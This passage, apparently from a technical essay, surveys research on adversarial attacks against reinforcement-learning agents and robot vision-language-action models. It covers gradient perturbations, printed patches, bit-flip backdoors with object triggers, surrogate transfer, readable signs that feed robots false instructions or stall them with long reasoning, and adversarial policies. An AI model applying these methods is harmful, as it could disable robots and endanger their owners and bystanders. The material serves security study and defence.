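Huang and colleagues tested FGSM on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained policies for each game with DQN and with two algorithms that learn action probabilities directly, TRPO and A3C. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights, kept at most three of the best, and averaged the return over ten runs.

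With pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1, an attack with ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more in many cases. Every game and algorithm was vulnerable, but the DQN policies were more so than the others, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Perturbations computed on a separately trained policy reduced the return less, though often still by a lot.

An ordinary image file stores brightness in 256 levels, about 0.004 apart on this scale, so rounding to the nearest level erases a change of 0.001. An attacker could make such a change only by altering the numbers after the program had converted the image, which requires access to the agent's software. The result is strong evidence that these networks were fragile, but an attacker could not reproduce a perturbation that small with a printed sticker.

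Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the same total change in a few pixels. With ε = 0.001 and 28,224 inputs, the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixels white. For a given ε, this version did the most damage. In one Pong example, the attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point. A person watching would notice the extra ball, but nobody checks the input of an agent playing alone.

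These were small networks without defences, and the results are nine years old. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that recent defences based on diffusion models, which generate realistic images, weaken attacks of limited size even when the limit, ε, is large.

### Preparing a sticker

A sticker has to work from many distances and angles, so its designer needs a lot of practice runs. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the task as a search for one patch δ that maximises

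E[*J*(*P*(*x*, δ, *T*))],

the average damage *J* over many camera images *x* and many random placements *T*, where *P* pastes the patch into the image. Someone with the weights can compute this average, and its gradient with respect to every pixel of the patch, before printing anything. In the street they need no software access at all.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested a patch of this kind, prepared with white-box access, on vision-language-action models. The attack succeeded every time in all task suites. By the same measure, the robot failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary one, so covering part of the view accounts for some of the failures. In a physical test, experimenters held the printed patch in view of the camera while a robot arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm moved to the position they had chosen and stayed there. It resumed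 work when they took the patch away and stopped again when they brought it back.

Vision-language-action models commonly learn from recorded demonstrations, though Lu and colleagues note that some developers add reinforcement learning. These models are therefore imperfect evidence about policies trained by reward alone. However, the patch acts on the finished network, and the attacker calculates gradients the same way regardless of how the network was trained.

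### Wrong actions and lost reward

Changing an agent's action may reduce its expected return only slightly. When the delivery robot is on a wide, empty pavement, going forward might have a *Q*-value of 6.2 and going left 6.0, so an attacker who makes it go left lowers its expected return by 0.2. Beside the canal, turning left has a value of 5 and going forward −20, so making it go forward lowers its expected return by 25. FGSM's loss contains only the action probabilities, so it doesn't distinguish between these two situations. FGSM also pushes the policy away from its most probable action without choosing the replacement, which may be nearly as good. At the next step, the robot takes a new image and may correct its course.

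An attacker who wants to minimise the victim's expected discounted return has to optimise the whole series of perturbations δ₀, δ₁, δ₂, …, which is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker's action at each step is a perturbation, its reward is the negative of the victim's, and the victim's fixed policy is part of its environment. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) names two methods, SA-RL and PA-AD, that train an attacker this way.

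*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Zhang and colleagues, using the same formulation, found that a globally optimal policy may not exist if an optimal attacker controls the observations. This matters to the premise that some weaknesses are permanent, because the owner would then have no single best policy to train towards, however much they train.

#### Using the victim's own value estimate

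Many agents estimate their future return, and an attacker with the weights can use that estimate to guide an attack. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) does this to DreamerV3, an agent that keeps a running summary of what it has observed. Disturbing one frame at a time works poorly on such an agent because the summary dilutes isolated changes. *CIVA* chooses perturbations that lower the agent's estimate, restricts them to 32 directions in the image that had lowered it in rehearsal, and changes them smoothly from frame to frame.

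On a simulated walking task, the attack reduced the average reward from 952 to 704, or by 26%. The rival method PA-AD changed the agent's action probabilities more than any other method in the comparison, but reduced the reward by only 17%. A variant of Wang and colleagues' attack targeted the agent's prediction of its next reward instead of its long-run value. It shifted the action probabilities almost as much as the full attack, but reduced the reward by only 5%.

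In Pong, the full attack cut the agent's score from 21 to 3. A positive score means that the agent still won more points than its opponent. Each figure is an average over only five episodes, and all of them come from one type of agent.

This attack needs the value network as well as the policy, but a robot trained with an algorithm like DDPG may carry only the policy network (the actor). An attacker who extracted its weights would then have to train a substitute value network first.

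#### Planning over several time scales

The advantage-based temporal attack of He and colleagues learns from records of earlier attacks. Each record contains what the victim observed, how the attacker changed it, what the victim did, and what reward followed. From these, the method estimates an advantage *A*, which measures how much better a particular perturbation works than is usual in that situation. Such estimates can be wildly high in unfamiliar situations, so the method compresses them:

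*Ã* = *A* / (1 + λ|*A*|).

With λ = 1, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09, while an implausible 100 becomes 0.99. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, then generates each perturbation from the recent history of observations, actions and perturbations. It uses short, medium and long windows of that history, so a perturbation can both change the next action and fit a longer plan.

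The table gives the average scores of four victims in the game Breakout. The attacker had the weights in both attacked cases.

| Victim's training algorithm | No attack | FGSM | Advantage-based temporal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 356 | 34 | 7 |
| A3C | 385 | 35 | 8 |
| TRPO | 416 | 35 | 6 |
| PPO | 427 | 41 | 7 |

FGSM had already removed about 90% of the score, so planning added little in absolute terms. Planning doesn't always help, either. PA-AD left the same victims with 46 to 66 points, more than FGSM did. The difference is much clearer on a hardened victim. In Pong, a DQN agent trained on perturbed observations scored 17.9 without an attack, 16.1 under FGSM and −10.2 under the temporal attack. An owner who tested that agent only with FGSM would think it was nearly immune.

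In He and colleagues' football experiments, the player with the ball often lost control of it under the gradient attacks. Under the temporal attack, which uses extra planning, the player tended to pass to an opponent, giving the other team a chance to score.

The method depends heavily on the quality of its training examples. On Seaquest, an unattacked DQN agent scored 2,385. An attacker trained on 20,000 episodes in which FGSM had cut the reward by more than 80% lowered the score to 360, while one trained on the same number of random attacks lowered it only to 2,326. FGSM used the agent's gradients to produce the more effective examples. At the delivery robot's 40 crossings a day, collecting 20,000 episodes on the street would take 500 days.

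However, other factors sometimes mattered more than having the victim's weights. When He and colleagues prepared the temporal attack on a surrogate, the Breakout victims scored 20 to 28 points, less than they did under FGSM with the real weights. Their attacker could still practise in the game itself.

### Reading the victim's internal state

An opponent in the same game can use the weights without changing the victim's observations. If it can run a copy of the victim on the current scene, it can read the copy's calculations before choosing its move. Casper and colleagues measured how much this helps in Google Research Football, a simulator in which each agent controls a team of eleven.

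They trained 20 victims for 50 million time steps each, half against a rule-based opponent and half against another learning agent. They then trained attackers to beat them, also for 50 million steps, with four kinds of access:

- the state of the game only, as a black-box control;
- the victim's action probabilities and value estimate;
- its latent activations, the numbers in the last internal layer before the network computes its action and value;
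- all of these together.

The action probabilities could help the attacker predict the victim's next move. The value estimate could help because one side's gain is roughly the other's loss, so an attacker that knows the victim's expected return has a good estimate of its own. The activations could help because they contain the victim's summary of the whole situation.

All three attackers with internal information beat the control, and the two that received the activations did best. After 5 million steps, those two performed as well as the control did after 50 million, and they continued to improve. The attacker that received only action probabilities and values gained less, but its gain was still statistically significant (p = 0.006, compared with 0.00002 or less for the other two). This result matters to a company with a public interface, because a server could return both of those outputs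 without revealing any weights.

A tenfold saving is large if the attacker has to practise against the deployed policy. At ten steps a second, 5 million steps take nearly six days of continuous play, and 50 million take nearly two months. The saving matters less to someone who already has the weights and a fast simulator, since they can run 50 million steps in private.

The attacker also has to know what the victim is observing at the same moment. This is easy in the football simulator, where both sides receive the same view of the pitch. On a pavement, a rival's robot would have to estimate what the delivery robot's cameras were recording, and any errors would carry over into the copied activations.

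The benefit was also smaller outside football. When Casper and colleagues trained attackers to make GPT-2, a small language model, produce abusive text by altering its activations, the attackers that could read the activations learned faster but ended up performing about as well as those that could not. White-box attackers also gave no clear improvement when the researchers trained a simulated running robot against them to make it more robust.

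### Changing the weights

Someone who holds a language model's weights can also remove its trained safeguards, such as its refusal to help with dangerous requests, and run the altered copy. If an attacker can also write to the memory of a company's robots, knowing the weights greatly reduces how much they must change.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied the smallest possible change to a model's weights, flipping one stored bit from 0 to 1 or the reverse. Hardware researchers have caused such flips by disturbing neighbouring memory cells, an effect called Rowhammer. Gao and colleagues made the flips in software and measured how they affected robots controlled by models whose weights were stored as eight-bit integers. A model with 7 billion such weights has 56 billion bits.

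In simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, flipping three bits chosen using gradients cut the success rate of OpenVLA, an openly released model, from 88% to zero, with the robot failing all 50 attempts. After 300 random flips, it still succeeded 80% of the time. In OpenVLA-OFT, a later version, flipping 100 bits chosen by the size of the weight, which requires reading the weights but not computing gradients, barely changed the robot's movements.

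The number of flips an attack needed depended on the action head, the part of the network that turns internal calculations into movements. OpenVLA picks each movement from 256 numbered options. OpenVLA-OFT computes the movement directly, and a single well-chosen flip in its action head was enough to make it fail. π₀ and π₀.₅ start from random noise and refine it into a movement over several steps, a method called flow matching.

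| Model | Action head | Success before | Chosen flips for zero success | Success after 300 random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Numbered options | 88% | 3 | 80% |
| π₀ | Flow matching | 70% | About 100 | Close to unchanged |
| π₀.₅ | Flow matching | 93% | 300 | 97% |

The repeated refinement may dampen the errors, but Gao and colleagues present their analysis of the cause as exploratory. The difference also depends partly on the attacker's skill. An earlier version of their attack needed about 1,000 flips to disable π₀. A better objective cut that to about 100, and a future method might need even fewer.

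Small errors also build up over a task. Three flips shifted each of OpenVLA's movements only modestly, but the robot made about 200 movements in a row. On LIBERO's longest tasks, one flip cut the success rate to zero. In a separate test of single movements, three flips reversed the gripper command 99% of the time but barely changed the arm's motion.

The researchers also tried the attack on a real robot arm putting a block into a bowl. The arm succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with its original weights, 16 of 20 after 100 random flips, and none of 20 after 100 chosen flips. Nearly all the chosen flips were in the final layer, while the random ones were spread over the whole model. A fairer control would have used random flips in the final layer, which might also have done damage.

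Nobody produced these bit flips through a hardware fault. Gao and colleagues note that the more fragile models require only one to five flips, about as many as earlier hardware work has produced, but whether an attacker can reach the particular bits depends on the device. They make no such claim for the hundreds of flips that flow matching requires.

Protecting only some of the weights can help, depending on the model. Gao and colleagues protected one early layer of OpenVLA, which holds 3.1% of the weights, and let the attacker search again among the rest. The robot still succeeded 60% of the time after 100 flips. When they instead protected a random portion of similar size, it succeeded only 10% of the time after three flips. Partial protection failed on π₀, where the attacker switched to other weights even when 14% of the action-generating part was protected.

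Gao and colleagues also tried to plant a backdoor that would make the robot fail only when a checkerboard pattern was in view, but this ruined its normal performance as well. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later succeeded with 68 flips and an ordinary object as the trigger. The attack built on features that the network already used to recognise objects, so it required access to the network's internal activations as well as its weights. On OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7, another robot model, Zhao, Liu and colleagues report attack success rates of 90% to 100%, while task success without the trigger fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. Tests that never include the trigger would probably miss such a small change.

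In one set of tests, the backdoor's trigger was a red mug. Green and blue mugs had little effect, but an orange one reduced the robot's success rate to 65% in one orientation, so an owner might discover the backdoor by accident. Retraining should disrupt this kind of attack more than it disrupts a sticker attack, because the attacker chose the bits for one set of weights and would have to repeat the search on the new ones.

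## What an attacker can do knowing the design but not the weights

An engineer who leaves the delivery company may remember the policy's architecture, training algorithm and hyperparameters but have no copy of the weights. They can't compute the deployed policy's gradient, but they can train their own policy with the same design and use its gradient instead.

### Attacking through a surrogate

The attack has four steps:

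1. Train a surrogate with the victim's architecture, algorithm and hyperparameters until it does the task well. This takes the victim's training environment or a good substitute for it.
2. Take an observation *x* that the victim is about to receive, and compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss, ∇ₓ*L*′.
3. Turn the gradient into a perturbation. With the fast gradient sign method, this is η = ε sign(∇ₓ*L*′).
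4. Give the victim *x* + η in place of *x*.

An attacker can also use the surrogate to prepare a sticker. Only the last step involves the victim, so the company's logs contain no trace of the preparation.

The surrogate's weights will differ from the victim's even if every setting matches, because training starts from random numbers. But the perturbation acts on the function a network computes, and different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, would change many numbers in the weight file but not the robot's behavior.

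Two separately trained policies will not match that closely, but partial agreement can be enough. Take the linear policy with 100 inputs, weights of +0.1 or −0.1, and a margin of 0.5 in favour of stopping. Suppose the surrogate's weights have the same sign as the victim's for a fraction *p* of the inputs. An attack computed on the surrogate moves those inputs the right way and the others the wrong way, so it reduces the victim's margin by

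10ε*p* − 10ε(1 − *p*) = 10ε(2*p* − 1).

If *p* is 1, the attack succeeds once ε exceeds 0.05, just as it does with the real weights. If *p* is 0.75, ε has to exceed 0.1, if *p* is 0.6, it has to exceed 0.25, and if *p* is 0.5, the surrogate is useless.

The more inputs a policy has, the more a slight agreement between the surrogate and the target helps the attacker. For a linear policy with 28,224 inputs and weights of equal size, a perturbation computed from a surrogate that matches only 51% of the weights' signs has more than three times the typical effect of a random one. Deep networks aren't linear, so only experiments can establish how well the gradients of two trained policies agree.

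### Transfer between separately trained policies

Researchers had already seen attacks transfer between image classifiers, which usually learn from a fixed set of pictures. Huang and colleagues gave a reason to expect less transfer in reinforcement learning, where each agent gathers its own examples. One delivery robot might find the short cut across the cycle lane early in training and go on to see thousands of cyclists. Another, with the same design but different starting weights, might settle on the main road and see hardly any. The two networks could then learn to rely on quite different features of the image.

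To find out, they compared two kinds of transfer on their four Atari games. In transfer across policies, the attacker knows the architecture, algorithm and hyperparameters, and lacks only the victim's random initialization. In transfer across algorithms, the attacker doesn't know the algorithm or the hyperparameters either. For example, the attacker might use a policy trained with DQN to compute perturbations for a victim trained with TRPO.

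Attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less. Both kinds of transfer lowered the score less than an attack with the real weights did, and transfer across algorithms lowered it the least. Even transfer across algorithms reduced the score significantly in most games, especially at larger ε.

For most combinations of game and algorithm, a surrogate trained with a different algorithm from the target's worked almost as well as the real weights when the attack concentrated its change in a few pixels. This may be because such a change can affect something every good policy relies on. In Pong, for example, any policy that plays well has to follow the ball, so a fake ball should mislead all of them. A faint pattern spread over the whole screen probably depends more on the details of one network.

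Both kinds of attacker had the training environment, so neither result applies to someone who has to guess what the simulated city looks like. Both also had the victim's architecture, because Huang and colleagues used the same network layout for every policy, whatever the algorithm. They also kept only the best policies, which probably made the surrogates and victims more alike. In a few cases, such as Seaquest with A3C, only one policy qualified, so there was no second policy of the same kind to attack it with.

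Two other papers place stricter limits on the attacker. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) assumes the attacker cannot simply train a replacement agent. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) assumes the attacker intercepts the agent's observations and may also see its actions and rewards.

Chen and colleagues also found, in Pong, that attacks succeeded more often when the surrogate and the victim used algorithms from the same family. They produced 1,000 perturbed images from each surrogate with the fast gradient sign method and tried them on victims from five algorithm families. However, each matching surrogate had been trained to imitate its victim, while the others had trained from scratch, so imitation may account for some of the improvement. The perturbations were also large, with an ε of 0.15, or 150 times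 the value that had halved many scores in the earlier white-box experiments.

### Whether a design can stay secret

If attacks work better when the surrogate has the same design as the target policy, the owner has a reason to hide the design as well as the weights. The design is hard to hide because engineers change jobs and companies publish papers. An attacker who has narrowed the design to five candidates can also train a surrogate for each and look for a perturbation that works on all five.

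An agent's behaviour may also reveal part of its design. Chen and colleagues built a classifier that takes a sequence of an agent's actions and predicts which of five families of algorithms trained the agent: DQN, PPO, A2C, ACER or ACKTR. For each of two tasks, Cart-Pole and Pong, they trained 50 policies per family and recorded 50 action sequences from each policy. The classifier was a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory.

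On Cart-Pole, with sequences of 200 actions, the classifier picked the right family 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for random guessing. The table gives the accuracy for each family, first for policies with the default settings and then for policies whose networks had one more layer than those the classifier was trained on.

| Victim's algorithm family | Default settings | One extra layer |
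|---|---|---|
| A2C | 82% | 72% |
| PPO | 99% | 65% |
| ACER | 54% | 59% |
| ACKTR | 82% | 66% |
| DQN | 95% | 96% |
| Average | 82.4% | 71.6% |

The 82.4% accuracy is probably too high for an attacker facing an unfamiliar policy. The researchers split their data at random by sequence, with 50 sequences from each policy, so nearly every policy in the test set would also have appeared in the training set. The classifier could have learned to recognise individual policies. The tests with altered settings are more convincing because they used newly trained victims. Changing the learning rate or the length of training gave average accuracies of 78% to 80%, and the extra layer gave the lowest average, 71.6%.

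The classifier still recognised DQN policies 96% of the time after their networks were given a second hidden layer. This rules out the possibility that it was only detecting network size, since the DQN networks had one hidden layer by default and the others had two. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between DQN and the other algorithms to how DQN works, since it is the only one of the five without an actor network.

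An attacker can also watch several episodes and take the most common answer. At the average accuracy, the majority answer from five episodes would be right about 96% of the time if errors were independent. The real figure is probably lower, because a policy that looks like the wrong family in one episode is likely to look like it in the next.

*Revealing the Risk of Hyper-parameter Leakage in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* tries to infer the individual settings as well. Its attack, HyperInfer, generates states intended to make differently configured policies respond differently, instead of relying on states from ordinary play. It then learns how those responses relate to the settings. This makes sense for Cart-Pole, where any two good policies will make much the same small corrections while the pole is nearly upright. Their choices are more likely to differ when the cart is moving fast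 and the pole is already falling.

HyperInfer's accuracy exceeded 90% in some cases, including PPO on CartPole. With a physical robot, an attacker may find it harder to create a revealing state than to interpret the robot's response. A query interface would let the attacker submit any image, but without one the attacker would have to arrange the scene physically.

CartPole is also one of the smallest control problems. The agent receives four numbers and chooses between two actions, so anyone can train hundreds of policies for it with little computing power. Training 250 policies for a delivery robot would take far more, and the attacker would need the simulated city. The victim policies also came from a public software library, and the correct algorithm was always among the classifier's five choices. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier would fail on an algorithm outside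 its list, or on a policy that combined several models.

A harder task might reveal more about the algorithm, though. The classifier did better on Pong than on Cart-Pole, and identified every DQN policy correctly. Chen and colleagues think Pong's six actions carry more information than Cart-Pole's two, and a robot's steering and speed carry more still. But most of the variation in a delivery robot's movements comes from its route and the traffic, which would hide any trace of the algorithm. Experiments on Cart-Pole and Pong can't show which effect is larger.

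### Private agents built on public models

If a company builds its robot on a public vision-language-action model, an attacker can use that base model as a surrogate instead of training one or deducing the design. The company's further training changes the weights, but it starts from the public ones, so the private policy may still process images much as the base model does.

Lu and colleagues tested how far this helps, using OpenVLA as the surrogate. They attacked versions of OpenVLA-OFT, which is OpenVLA trained further with a different recipe. They also attacked π₀, which has a different architecture, base model and training data. The attacker could compute gradients only on the surrogate. The patch covered about 5% of the camera image.

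The table shows how often each robot completed its tasks in the LIBERO simulator. The researchers prepared one patch on simulated scenes and another on recordings of real robots. UADA is an earlier attack that tries to change the surrogate's actions directly. In this test, it was also prepared on simulated scenes.

| Victim | No patch | Patch from simulated scenes | Patch from real-robot recordings | UADA patch |
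|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (the surrogate) | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.75% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% | 41.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a separate model for each group of tasks | 97% | 43.5% | 61.5% | 61.25% |
| π₀ | 92% | 86% | 83.5% | 91.5% |

The patch from simulated scenes almost completely disabled one private model related to the surrogate, but it lowered the success rate of π₀, an unrelated model, by only six percentage points. A company that builds on a public model is therefore much more vulnerable to this attack than one that uses an unrelated model. A patch of random noise reduced the surrogate's success rate only from 76.5% to 71.7%, so covering part of the view doesn't explain the failures.

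UADA was the strongest attack on the surrogate but was much weaker on the related models. An owner who tested a policy only with UADA patches could therefore underestimate what an attacker can do with a surrogate. Lu and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to overfitting. The UADA patches look somewhat like the robot's gripper, which suggests that they exploit what one model has learned about one robot.

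Their own method aims at the surrogate's features, the numbers that its image-processing layers pass on to the rest of the network. It assumes that the victim's features are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's,

*f*_victim(*x*) = *f*_surrogate(*x*)*A* + *e*(*x*),

where *A* is a matrix and *e* is whatever the matrix fails to capture. In their measurements, a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the target model's features. Suppose a patch moves the surrogate's features by a distance ‖Δ*z*‖. The victim's features must then move by at least

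σ_min‖Δ*z*‖ − ε_E,

where σ_min is the smallest factor by which *A* stretches any direction, and ε_E limits how much the patch can change *e*. With a shift of 10, a σ_min of 0.5 and an ε_E of 1, the victim's features move by at least 4. With a σ_min of 0.05, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. Nor does it guarantee that the new features lead to a worse movement, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

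The experiments support aiming at features. Without that part of the objective, the success rate of the separate OpenVLA-OFT models against the patch from real recordings rose from 61.5% to 85.75%. The method's three other components draw the model's attention to the patch, make the patch conflict with the robot's instruction, and harden the surrogate during the search. Removing any one of them raised the success rate by two points or less, too little to distinguish from chance over 400 attempts.

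The patch also worked better when the surrogate and the target had trained on similar tasks. The researchers made the patch from simulated scenes using a version of OpenVLA trained on LIBERO's long tasks. It cut the success rate of the separate OpenVLA-OFT model for those tasks from 94% to 3%, and several of the older patches did about as well against that model. The other three models, which had trained on different groups of tasks, still succeeded 43% to 66% of the time. The patch made from real recordings was weaker against both kinds of OpenVLA-OFT, but its surrogate had not trained on LIBERO at all, so the unfamiliar scenes and the less similar surrogate could both be responsible.

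Lu and colleagues also tested their patches on a physical robot. It attempted three tasks three times each and failed every time. Nine attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a printed patch can work even if the attacker doesn't have the victim's weights. These results mean that the delivery company's choice of base model affects its security.

### Signs that the model can read

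Robots controlled by vision-language models can also be attacked with written text, because they process any writing in view of the camera. Networks with quite different designs interpret a written sentence the same way, whereas a patch transfers best between models with similar features. An attacker may therefore need to know little more than that the robot's policy includes a model that can read.

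*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) uses misleading signs to give such agents false instructions. The attack searches for promising words, collects them in a dictionary, and uses another model to compose the signs. The researchers tested it on agents for emergency drone landings, driving and tracking objects from the air, and on a real robotic vehicle, and report that it outperformed earlier attacks. Against the delivery robot, an attacker might put up a notice beside the pavement that tells deliveries to use the cycle lane. The robot would read the notice through its camera, so the attacker wouldn't have to break into its software.

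A sign can also delay a robot without changing its decision. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so longer answers take more time. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, looked for signs that make a model produce pages of reasoning before it acts. They searched on a surrogate, the public model Gemma3-27B-it, using only its answers, not its gradients.

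They began with 1,500 sentences that contained calculations, moral dilemmas, requests for computer code and similar demands, and measured how much each one lengthened the answer to a simple driving question. They then compared the openings of the answers to the 150 most effective sentences and the 150 least effective. Each word *w* received the score

log[(count in long answers + 1) / (count in short answers + 1)].

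"Ethical" scored 4.26, which corresponds to a ratio of about 71.

These scores reduced the computation needed for the rest of the search. The researchers split the effective sentences into five parts, such as the scenario, the conflict and the final request, and recombined them over 15 generations of 50 candidates. They scored each candidate on the first 32 tokens of the answer and generated full answers only for the most promising ones. The early score predicted the total delay well, with a rank correlation of 0.73. A resulting sign might make a child's life depend on the robot's choice and require the robot to write an algorithm before choosing. In one case, the model repeatedly wrote that there was no child in the picture and restarted its reasoning.

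The researchers tested the four best signs on 3,000 new road scenes and three models. The signs multiplied response time by 2.25 to 6.96 on Gemma3, 1.81 to 3.11 on Qwen3-VL, and 1.15 to 2.24 on Kimi-VL. Gemma3 was also the model used to develop the signs, although Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up* describes it as closely related to that model. The Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL results are therefore the better estimate of the effect on a model the attacker has never tried.

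The exact slowdown factors are not very stable. One sign made Kimi-VL 2.24 times slower on the full set of scenes but 4.54 times slower on a subset of 100, where the researchers also averaged the times differently. Random text of similar length made almost no difference on any of the three models, so the content of the sign clearly matters. But readable text doesn't automatically transfer between models. Prompts from an earlier attack on text-only models, printed on the same part of the image, made Gemma3 2.4 to 3.8 times slower but hardly affected the other two.

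In a physical test, Han and colleagues printed a sign on A3 paper and placed it about two metres from a robot's camera. The order of the models by slowdown changed, with Kimi-VL taking 4.74 times as long to respond, Qwen3-VL 2.06 times and Gemma3 2.03 times. An attacker could not have predicted which robot would slow down most just from knowing which model the search had used.

The robot stood still throughout, and all three models attacked were general-purpose ones instructed to act as a driving assistant, not policies trained to drive. They were also slow even without the attack. In one example, the answer took 8.2 seconds with random text in view and 47.7 seconds with the attacker's sign. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel about 12 metres while waiting for the first answer and 72 metres while waiting for the second. A model that needs eight seconds to answer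 is too slow to control the brakes, so the danger applies mainly to slower decisions, such as choosing a route or working out how to get past roadworks.

Limiting the length of the answer would prevent the longest delays, even if the attacker knew about the limit. Help Net Security considers such a limit, together with a timeout and a simpler backup policy, almost free. The company would still have to choose the backup carefully, because if the robot stopped whenever the model ran out of time, anyone could use a printout to strand it in the cycle lane.

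## What an attacker can do by playing against the agent

A rival company that sends its own robots down the same pavement can practise against the delivery robot and repeat whatever makes it fail, even if the company knows nothing about the robot's weights or design. Owners sensibly stop changing a policy once they have tested it, but this makes the attack easier.

### Treating the victim as part of the environment

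When two players learn at the same time, each one's best move depends on an opponent who keeps changing. A frozen victim removes that difficulty for the attacker, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, explain. Write *a*_α for the attacker's action and *a*_ν for the victim's. The dynamics of their shared world, *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*_α, *a*_ν), depend on both. If the victim always follows the same policy π_ν, the attacker can average over its possible actions:

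*T*_α(*s′* | *s*, *a*_α) = Σ_{a_ν} π_ν(*a*_ν | *s*) *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*_α, *a*_ν).

The attacker's reward is averaged in the same way. Only the attacker's action is left to choose, so the two-player game becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the victim is part of the environment.

Suppose the rival's robot stops in front of the delivery robot, which then stops with probability 0.70, goes forward with probability 0.25 and turns left with probability 0.05. Going forward puts the delivery robot in the cycle lane 20% of the time, turning left does so 90% of the time, and stopping never does. Blocking the path therefore has a 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.095 chance of putting the delivery robot in the cycle lane. The rival can estimate this chance without knowing any of the other probabilities, by blocking the path 200 times and counting about 19 successes. It can then compare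 the result with that of another manoeuvre. A reinforcement-learning algorithm makes such comparisons for long sequences of moves.

The reduction lets an attacker search for a weakness, but there may not be one. In rock-paper-scissors, nobody can gain on average against a player who chooses at random with equal odds, but a player who picks rock half the time and the others a quarter each loses on average to an opponent who always plays paper. Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, against current or older copies of themselves. Idealised versions of self-play end in a strategy that nobody can exploit, but real training runs may not, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

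The reduction fails if the victim changes while the attacker is practising, because *T*_α changes too. Gleave and colleagues consider a fixed victim realistic, since engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then leave it unchanged. The victim can act randomly, provided the probabilities stay the same. Memory is more of a problem, because if the victim's next action depends on what it saw a minute ago, the attacker can't see everything that determines that action. But several of the victims that Gleave and colleagues attacked had networks with memory, and some of them still lost.

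The attacker also needs enough encounters to learn from, and must know which encounters involve the victim.

The same reduction applies to an attacker who tampers with a robot's motor commands. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained adversarial policies to steer two simulated robots to chosen locations. Each victim and each adversarial policy trained for 5 million steps. The method doesn't need the victim's weights, but it assumes the attacker has a working copy of the victim (or a surrogate) and of its environment.

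In one of the two tasks, attackers that saw only the victim's commands and the distance to their own target reached it about 11 times per episode, while attackers that also saw the victim's sensor readings reached it about six times. These averages include attackers that had barely learned anything. Four of the five attackers with less information reached high rewards in training, compared with two of the five with more. The extra readings probably made the problem harder to learn in the time available. Lee and colleagues expect that substantially retraining the victim would force the attacker to train again.

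### Winning by falling over

Gleave and colleagues took their victims from a public collection of robots that other researchers had trained by self-play in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The tasks were a penalty shoot-out, a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker, and sumo wrestling between two humanoids or two four-legged robots. The attackers could use the simulator and play as many matches as they wanted. Although the victims' weights were public, the attack used only the victims' actions.

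The attacker received a single reward at the end of each match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. It trained for 20 million steps, between 1.5% and 2.9% of the 680 million to 1,360 million steps the victims had trained for. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores. These figures slightly understate the computation the attack needed, because the researchers trained five attackers per victim and reported the best, and had first tried 100 random combinations of training settings on two of the tasks.

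In the running game, an ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the trained attacker won 86% without standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Physical obstruction is unlikely to explain that, but the victim might have been unprepared for such an odd opponent. To test this, the researchers tried opponents that moved at random and opponents that did nothing. These won less than 1% of matches in the running and sumo games, though they won 30% to 50% of the penalty shoot-outs, where a striker can miss without the goalkeeper's help.

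The best evidence that the runner fell because of what it saw comes from a test in which the researchers blinded it to its opponent. They replaced the positions of the opponent's joints, which the runner normally receives, with fixed numbers from a typical starting position. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%, but it won 99% of the time against the attacker. If the attacker had been winning by getting in the way, it would have found a blind runner easier to stop.

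Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations inside the victims' networks during matches. They fitted a statistical model to the activations produced by ordinary opponents, then calculated how probable the activations produced by other opponents were under that model. The attacker's were the least probable, but the random opponent's were only slightly more probable. Since random opponents nearly always lost in most of the games, unusual activations alone can't explain the attacker's wins. The attacker seems to have found particular unusual activations that lead the victim to take bad actions.

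The method worked less well where the attacker had to stay upright. In humanoid sumo, a wrestler that falls loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against two others, the attacker won 62% and 45% of the time, less often than the best ordinary opponents. It performed poorly against the four-legged wrestlers.

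Gleave and colleagues interpret that last result as a sign that victims are easier to attack when the attacker controls more of what they observe. A humanoid opponent contributes 24 numbers to the victim's observation, compared with 15 for a four-legged one. But a four-legged opponent is also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the observation's size.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

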